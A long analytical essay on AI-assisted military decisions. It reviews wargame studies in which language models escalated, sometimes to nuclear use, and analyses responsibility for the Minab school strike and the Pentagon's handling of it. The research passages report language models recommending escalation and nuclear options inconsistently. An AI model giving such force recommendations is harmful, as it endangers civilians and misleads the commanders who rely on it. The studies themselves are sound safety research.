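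The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with advanced models and that they could plausibly occur in military systems, but they give no example of an enemy causing one in a deployed system. Armies have also long deceived human observers with decoys and false messages. Combining several kinds of sensor can make deception harder, because a decoy that looks like a launcher on camera must also produce the right heat and radar return. That protection weakens if the software merges the readings into one recommendation without showing the analyst that the sensors disagreed.

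### Language models in simulated crises

A team can endanger its own state by recommending too much force, even when no one has deceived it. Researchers have studied this mainly through wargames in which language models play governments or advise them. Companies have since replaced the models tested in the 2024 studies, so those studies are most useful as a record of how earlier models behaved.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

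All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models that companies had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent or less of the other two models' actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time.

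That experiment had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

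Some of the remaining differences were towards restraint. In the first part of the game, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated teams hardly argued, and telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A planner who used such a model to predict a hot-headed opponent's behaviour could therefore get much the same prediction as for a cautious opponent.

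In a third study from that year, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation and used software to compare the meaning of every pair. All five models gave answers that differed in substance as well as wording. For most of the models, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the model's random choice of words did.

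### Later models and possible remedies

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict these models were premature because users could control escalation themselves. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Reducing the randomness of the model's word choice almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

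These effects are large for such simple changes, though the simulated crises still escalated somewhat. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. Even when a show of force would have prevented an invasion, a model that never recommends one will score well. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the score, two headquarters using the same model may get very different advice because their staff wrote different instructions.

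Newer models did not behave more cautiously in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in between 64 and 86 percent of its games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

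GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and their forecasts were wrong when accuracy mattered most. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. There were also few games of each kind. Still, an army that had tested the model only in exercises without deadlines would have had a misleading record of how it behaves.

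The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models' advice one question at a time. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use the weapons less than 2 percent of the time.

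All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 percent. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect real differences in strategy and is not evidence of bias.

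Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but in under 2 percent of these answers, partly because a game gives a model many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would give about a 28 percent chance over 16 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, because in a game each side responds to the other's escalation and one side has to win. A model that gives restrained answers to single questions may therefore still escalate over a long crisis.

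### Whether a wargame resembles a command post

A commander could reasonably object that none of these experiments resembles a headquarters, where officers can ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message, and a person makes the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions are not meant to reproduce real use. When they offered "None of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Their study also had no human players, so it can't show whether experts would have been more restrained or consistent than the models.

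The rules of a game can also encourage escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two invented countries in which only one has nuclear weapons and wins at once by using them. A model that launches may simply be playing to win. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. If a model refuses in one setting and launches in the other, it is hard to say which response shows its "real" tendency.

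This objection defeats the claim that a language model in a headquarters would use nuclear weapons as often as one in a game. It does less to answer the concern about predictability. The advice changed with the deadline, the country and the wording, and sometimes it changed when the same run was repeated. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in the contest between the two invented countries recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A military system with its own instructions and documents might be steadier, but someone would have to test it to find out. The most useful test would be to give some officers the system's advice and others none, then compare their decisions.

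A project at the Australian National University examines how AI might affect a state's decision to resort to force. Such a decision can depend on an assessment that has lost its caveats, evidence planted by an enemy and a list of options drafted by a model. Assaad and Williams warn of added complexity, which matters here because each of these inputs could make faults in the others harder to notice. A targeting cell that approves hundreds of strikes a day can check a sample to estimate how often it is wrong. A government can't estimate its error rate from its own record in this way, because it may face a decision about war only a few times in a generation, with different leaders and software each time.

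## Who is responsible for a failure nobody foresaw

When a human-machine team kills the wrong people, the victims' families will want to know who is to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when the machine can learn, there may be no one to blame, because its makers and operators cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do and so cannot be morally responsible for it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame for the harm.

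For a military team, the argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator could not have foreseen what the system would do.
3. The developer did not control how the armed forces used it.
4. It makes no sense to blame a machine.
5. So nobody is to blame.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) develops the argument with an imaginary aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it learns later. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less its commander controls what it does. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons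 is unethical, because a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this to our enemies, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

Sparrow's argument applies less well to today's teams than to his imaginary aircraft. He grants that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they do. But he thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. In his example, a pilot's display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft. An analyst who approves a target that Maven has marked is in much the same position.

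### What each person could foresee

A driver who reads text messages at the wheel cannot foresee which pedestrian she will hit, but we still blame her because she could foresee that kind of accident. The second premise therefore needs to distinguish between foreseeing a particular failure and foreseeing that kind of failure. An operator who relies on image recognition in snow is like this driver if he has read that it fails in snow, but not if nobody told him about the weakness.

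The more decisions a person makes, the more confidently they can foresee that at least one will be wrong. Suppose one target record in 200 is wrong, and the errors are independent. A reviewer who approves a single target has a 0.5 percent chance of approving a wrong one, and a reviewer who approves 50 has a 22 percent chance of approving at least one. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), so she can be almost certain that the list contains a mistake even though she can't tell which record is wrong.

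This alone does not make her blameworthy, because every large campaign contains errors. Her blame depends on whether she could reasonably have reduced their number. Still, she had much better grounds for expecting a failure than any of the reviewers did.

The first premise is reasonable only if it also holds people responsible for what they could have found out with reasonable effort. An army that skips testing its software is then at fault for skipping it. If people were to blame only for what they actually foresaw, the army could avoid blame by not testing. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of AI whose workings people cannot follow, warns that opacity could "shield users and designers by maintaining their ignorance".

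As for the third premise, developers decide what their software checks and which warnings it displays, even though they don't choose targets. Sparrow excuses those who disclose a weakness, so that excuse doesn't cover a developer who knew of one and didn't disclose it.

The fourth premise is that nobody, not even the machine, would be an appropriate subject of punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this premise. *Algorithmic fog of war* dismisses that challenge for legal purposes, because the Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute "persons". The dispute matters little for decision-support software, because a person has to approve its output.

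Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody but the operator, the developer and the machine could be to blame. The argument leaves out the people who chose to use the system, staffed the team and set its pace.

### Commanders, institutions and states

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. A commander can be at fault for deploying a team whose behaviour she could not predict, because she controlled the decision to deploy it. Sparrow would object that this punishes her for events outside her control. That is true if a court treats her as though she had ordered any resulting deaths, but not if it blames her for deploying the team.

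In its narrower legal sense, "command responsibility" makes a commander criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), on accountability for fully autonomous weapons, distinguishes this from direct responsibility for one's own acts. Command responsibility fits unforeseen failures poorly because there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake probably hasn't committed one either. The commander's own decision to deploy the team is a better basis for holding her to account.

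An institution can be at fault even when each of its members has done what their job required. Two offices may each cut their checks because each believes the other does them. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that the main failure in AI-assisted targeting lies in the incentives and political choices that make human oversight nominal. A government cannot imprison an institution, but it can require the institution to publish what happened, compensate the victims and change how it works.

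Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so victims don't have to identify the officer or analyst who made the mistake. But they must still show that the state broke a rule, and it may not have broken any if the attackers made every feasible check and none could have revealed the error.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous to call the death bad luck and drive on. The parents may demand an explanation, and he owes them one because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", which requires no fault. For a driverless lorry, he looks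 for it among the engineers, testers, regulatory officials and users.

Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't accept this as real responsibility. It is useful after a military error, though, because families could ask for an explanation without first proving that someone was careless. But if 20 people each explain a small part of the process, the family may still not learn why their child died. Kiener thinks the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice.

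Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps that people often treat as one. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain their own part, no official who answers to the public, or nobody who recognised beforehand that preventing the harm was their job. Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a state that pays compensation may still be unable to explain what happened.

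### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that someone takes the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error".

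The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and nothing there showed that workers had left valves closed on the backup pipes. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters. The designers and managers had more control over these conditions than the night shift did, but early press coverage focused on the operators. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems but still wrote that without human failures it would have been a "minor incident".

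A targeting analyst could easily end up in the same position. Her approval leaves a record with her name on it, while the decision to give each reviewer 72 seconds may leave no such record. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she had a real chance to catch the mistake. She deserves a good deal if she ignored a new photograph of a playground, but very little if she saw only a false label and already had another target waiting.

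Officials may also find it convenient to blame the software. That protects everyone who bought it, relied on it or set the pace.

### Duties under the law of armed conflict

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law. *Algorithmic fog of war* examines how far these rules depend on being able to foresee what a weapon will do.

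**Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets, so they need to know how well their weapon or targeting process separates these from civilian ones. A weapon that cannot separate them is unlawful in itself. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Attacking a whole neighbourhood with a precise weapon because one flat contains weapons is also unlawful.

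Proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Suppose a building has a 2 percent chance of being a school with 150 people inside. The most likely number of dead civilians is zero, but the average is three. The law doesn't prescribe this calculation, but a commander who doesn't know how often her records are wrong will probably treat the danger as zero.

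The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and minimize civilian harm. The law does not punish reasonable mistakes made in good faith, but attackers are expected to consider the available intelligence and the known characteristics of their weapons. To choose useful checks, they need some idea of which errors to look for.

Article 36 of the protocol requires a **weapons review**, in which a state determines before adopting a new weapon whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the treaty must hold a formal review. The duty assumes that tests can show how a weapon will behave in use. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it could behave unforeseeably, but accepts that no weapon is perfectly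 accurate. A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in fog, provided that the people who use it are told about them. The study cites the Patriot shootings of 2003 as a case where designers paid too little attention to the system's weaknesses, so the crews didn't know about them.

To meet these duties, an army must have some idea of how often the team and its system fail, and in what ways. None of the duties requires anyone to predict a particular failure, so an army can comply while using a system that sometimes fails unexpectedly.

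Criminal law requires more. The International Criminal Court generally requires that a defendant knew a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Even under a lower standard, the defendant must have been aware of a risk and accepted it. The commander in the example was almost certain that her list contained an error, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove what she knew about one attack, which had a 0.5 percent chance of error. This makes it hard to convict an individual for an unforeseen failure, even if the state broke the law.

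### Attacks that nobody can explain

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for Britain's Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether an attack can count as discriminating if nobody can explain how the AI behind it reached its result. He also asks whether good test results are enough. A system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous error.

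Boothby doesn't conclude that such attacks are always unlawful. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they set thresholds for different uses. A decision to go to war or use nuclear weapons might require a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten. He accepts that people make mistakes too, but thinks others can understand and learn from those mistakes, which may be impossible with an AI's mistakes.

 

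Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make a system perform badly, including bias, hacking and misread instructions. Taddeo and colleagues argue that nobody can complete such a list, so no complex system could meet this requirement if states took it literally. A more practical version would require testers to cover the known causes and state which of them they could not test.

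In his view, commanders may assume that the systems their state issues them are lawful, provided that they respect the limits set out in the review or the instructions for use. This is fair to commanders, who cannot audit software during a war. It also means that a poor review shifts much of the responsibility from the commander to the state.

That arrangement depends on a review having taken place. The Lieber Institute article assumes that reviewers will examine decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, but Article 36 refers to weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state could argue that a program that ranks targets is none of these because it does not fire anything. *Algorithmic fog of war* deals mainly with physical systems and leaves out purely digital ones that support decisions. If software like Maven is not reviewed, a commander who assumes that someone has checked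 its legality may be wrong.

A review would have to cover the data and the users as well as the software. Boothby wants tests to reproduce the type, source and quantity of data a system will receive in use. For a targeting platform, that would mean including some outdated records and checking whether the software or its users detected them. He adds that a change in intended use requires new legal advice, which matters for a platform that keeps acquiring new functions.

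### When every reviewer relied on the same record

The people who reviewed the school in Minab as a target relied on a database entry that still described it as a military facility. Those who saw only that entry, like the crews who launched the missiles, had little reason to expect this error and little chance of finding it. Blaming the last person to approve the target would make that person a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent.

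The same could happen to the Central Command staff who, according to officials, relied too much on Maven. It is fair to criticise them if someone had told them that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence. If nobody had, more of the fault lies with those who trained them and introduced the software. Palantir's statement that it was not responsible for the underlying data raises a similar issue. By Sparrow's reasoning, a warning that reached users before the strike would shift responsibility to them, but a clause in a contract they had never read would shift much less of it.

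Blaming the language model would also be premature. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have since pointed to the outdated record instead.

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 at least recorded them. The people who did not connect that analyst's tool to the main database had more control over whether the information reached anyone. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the data had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it.

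The case for individual fault is strongest against any senior commanders who knew that some records were out of date and approved the strikes anyway, as CNN's sources allege. They could have foreseen this kind of error, and they had some control over which targets to strike first. Political leaders who demanded a rapid assault and cut the civilian-harm staff probably also made such errors more likely.

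The state's responsibility does not depend on who among them was most at fault. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people.

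The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because carelessness alone is seldom enough for a war crime. Whether that phrase is justified depends largely on what commanders knew about the age of their records, and the Pentagon's unpublished investigation may contain the best evidence on that.

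The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Admiral Cooper, who ordered the investigation, heads the command that carried out the strike. The Straits Times reports that a defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. If the bill became law, the 30 days would begin only when officials declared the report complete.

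## Risks to institutional reputation

The Pentagon has not published its report on Minab, so voters, legislators and allies have to judge the US military without it. An institution's reputation is what such groups believe about its competence and conduct. Someone may think well of one and badly of the other, for example by believing that an army aims well but lies about its mistakes.

Each group provides something the institution needs, and can withdraw it. The public gives consent, mainly through elections. Legislators grant money and legal powers, and overseers such as inspectors general can approve or criticise how the institution uses them. Allies share intelligence, suppliers provide technology, and recruits and staff provide labour.

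*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, predicts that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in seriously harmful ways, leaders will reject them, operators will not use them, Congress will not fund them and the public will oppose them.

The Maven platform has so far continued to spread despite a terrible failure in a campaign that relied on it. However, many of its new users may have had no choice about using it, and few outsiders knew at first what part it had played.

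### The first days after Minab

A failure usually damages an institution's reputation in stages. Something goes wrong, outsiders find out, the institution explains it, someone investigates, and the institution either corrects the cause or leaves it. People can lose trust at any stage, so a bad explanation can add to the harm from the failure itself.

Outsiders quickly found evidence that the strike at Minab was American. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the site of the school. Yet the Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Within days, open-source investigators had found video of what was probably an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does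 not have, and weapons analysts later identified Tomahawk fragments.

On 4 March Defense Secretary Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating the Iran school strike. The next day Reuters reported that the military's initial inquiry pointed to US forces. President Trump still expressed doubt on 24 June, saying "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). He also said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report.

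The Pentagon had acted faster after the 2021 missile strike on an aid worker and his family in Kabul. It accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, and Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, apologised. Minab may be harder to explain because the mistakes behind it go back years, but the Pentagon did not need to trace them all before saying whose missile it was.

The long silence also helped Iran's government, which kept most foreign journalists out and filled the silence with its own account. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, a reference to the official death toll, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families for propaganda. Iran clearly saw the strike as a way to damage the United States' standing, but it is much less clear how many people changed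 their opinion as a result.

### Blaming the machine or the person

A human-machine team's failure is harder to explain than a mechanical one. When a bridge fails because of a cracked bolt, engineers can replace the bolt, inspect the others and tell the public why it should not happen again. After a human-machine team fails, its members may not know which contribution mattered most, and if nobody has measured how often the team errs, officials can't say how many similar mistakes remain.

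An early explanation may then need correcting. In March, officials told the New York Times that the Minab error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A preliminary Central Command assessment, described in the same article, found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By September, officials involved in the inquiry cited too much reliance on AI as one of the causes.

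Both explanations can be true, but to anyone following the news, officials seemed to clear the technology in the spring and partly blame it in the autumn.

Blaming the machine hurts the military's reputation because it amounts to admitting that the military depended on something it couldn't control. Three days before the strike, 75 percent of American adults said in a poll that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The result comes from Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,976 people for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. People who hold that view will want to know why commanders trusted the software and what else it got wrong.

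The usual reassurance about military AI is that a person makes the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said AI helps staff process information quickly while people keep the final authority over what to attack. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), a poll of Americans for an advocacy group, 73 percent supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life.

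But people had approved the target at Minab. Once the public knows that, a promise of human approval offers it nothing new, and it may start to doubt the value of that approval in other strikes. Calling the strike a human error also didn't satisfy critics who thought the error was avoidable. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Washington director Sarah Yager said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

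A more credible explanation would cover the team as a whole: which record the reviewers relied on, what they believed Maven was checking, how many other records had the same weakness, and what the Pentagon had changed since. This would take longer than naming a culprit, and someone would have to check a sample of the other targets to estimate how many records had the weakness.

### Letters from Congress and a report on hold

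Legislators asked for much of this within two weeks. On 11 March, 46 members of the U.S. Senate (2026), none of them Republican, asked Hegseth for the procedures that staff use to verify AI-generated targets. The next day, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than 100 other House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The U.S. Senate's *Final Letter to SASC on Iran Civilian Casualties* (2026) urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to hold its own inquiry, including into the role of AI.

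A general from outside Central Command led the military's investigation and submitted the findings in April, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that the delay since then came from the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

CNN's sources also said that by early July the military's leaders had not ordered an intelligence review of the Minab strike. Analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), almost always conduct one after a notable strike, studying all the available intelligence to work out what happened. One source said that the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated"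 Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director then lost his job.

Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not use it. If the second source is right about the motive, the Pentagon was protecting its leaders' reputation, and in doing so it made the next failure harder to foresee.

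Hegseth said in June that he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". In July more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings and asked for a plan to prevent another such strike. Later that month Kaine (2026) wrote to ask who still had to sign off on the report and what criteria they were using. Over 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again on 8 October.

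By then the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, officials told Bloomberg, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft defence bill, like the House's, would seek to force the release of the report and of other inquiries into civilian harm.

Republicans lost heavily on 3 November, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) describes some Republicans blaming the Iran war in general and the rise in petrol prices that followed. Nobody can separate the effect of one strike from the effects of the war and petrol prices, so the result is not clear evidence that the public has withdrawn its consent.

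A week later the House considered a resolution by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to impeach Hegseth on eight counts. It cited the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm office before the strike on the school, along with the war's legality and several unrelated matters. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Hegseth called the effort a "farce". Massie was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats.

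A vote so close to party lines is poor evidence of what legislators think about the military's targeting. Some Republicans complained. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information about the bombing and that he expected a full report. Control of the committees will give the Democrats more power to demand one.

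### Companies that withdrew

Suppliers have sometimes acted faster than legislators. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested against its involvement in AI targeting, as Shabibi recounts. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

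In both cases, the company's reputation was at stake as well as the customer's. Google's managers had to consider that employees could refuse to do the work, and the Pentagon lost technology because its supplier had lost the goodwill of its staff.

However, neither company left because a human-machine team had failed unpredictably. Google's employees objected to the purpose of the work, and the complaint about Microsoft's cloud was about what the Israeli unit chose to store on it. These cases show that suppliers can withdraw technology when they dislike how a customer uses it, but not whether an unforeseen failure would have the same effect. Palantir, for one, kept working on Maven after Minab.

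The damage to the Pentagon was also limited, because it found another supplier and Google later returned with an agreement for classified work. Losing a supplier could be more disruptive now that thousands of staff depend on one platform. Its break with Anthropic, which began as a dispute over contract terms, left the Pentagon with a language model that was hard to remove.

### What polls measure

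Public support for military AI can depend on what other countries are doing. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent were in favour, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Only 38 percent expected AI to improve the quality of national intelligence.

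Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults taken about three weeks after the strike on the school. Fifty-one percent opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. Among people born between 1997 and 2008, 69 percent opposed it and 24 percent supported it. Across all respondents, 45 percent supported the use of AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44 percent opposed it.

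Armed forces recruit mainly from that generation, but the poll had no question about whether AI would put anyone off enlisting. Trump claims the best recruitment figures in the military's history, according to The American Conservative's *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort*. Even if he is right, pay and the job market also affect recruitment, so the total would not be enough to tell whether Minab had discouraged some people.

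Opposition was three points higher in the 2026 poll than in the 2025 one, but the difference is weak evidence that Minab increased opposition. Gallup asked about developing weapons and Quinnipiac about selecting targets, and one survey was online while the other was by telephone. Even if the questions had matched, a three-point rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points, and for a change between two polls that each have this margin, the margin is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points.

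Americans also disagree about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), 44 percent said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25 percent said the military should be free to use them as it wants. Democrats favoured the companies by 64 to 10 percent, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24. The same decision may therefore improve an institution's reputation with one part of the public and damage it with another.

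All these polls measure opinions of AI or of rules for it. None measured whether people blame an institution more or less for a failure when AI was involved. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of a mistaken strike, except for how the target was chosen. One group would read that an analyst chose it, another that software did, and a third that an analyst approved the software's choice. Everyone would rate their trust in the armed forces. The researchers could also vary the official explanation to see whether an early admission helps.

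Many claims about reputational damage are not based on any measurement. In June ten Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that his cuts to the civilian-harm programme erode the military's moral standing, ProPublica reports. ProPublica also describes the "insurgent math" of the retired general Stanley McChrystal, who estimated that each innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. By that estimate, the 156 deaths at Minab would have created at least 1,560 enemies, but nobody has counted them. The effect on allies is even harder to observe, because a government that shares less intelligence has good reasons not to announce it.

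### Whether counting reputation rewards secrecy

One might object that an institution should not list damage to its reputation among the risks of AI, because an official whose job is to protect that reputation may decide that the best response to a failure is to hide it. A failure damages the institution's reputation only if it becomes known, but the people the institution kills or wrongly suspects are harmed either way.

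The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of being found out. Let *D* be the damage from a failure that the institution admits, *C* the extra damage if outsiders discover that it hid the failure, and *p* the chance that they do. Hiding the failure then has an expected cost of *p*(*D* + *C*), and it pays if:

p < D / (D + C)

If discovered concealment doubles the damage, so that *C* equals *D*, hiding a failure does less damage on average than admitting it whenever the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. After a missile strike on a school, that chance is close to 100 percent, so denial does more damage on average. For a person whom an intelligence agency wrongly flags, the chance may be closer to 5 percent, and *C* would have to be more than 19 times *D* for admission to do less damage. The objection is therefore much stronger for secret intelligence work than for air strikes.

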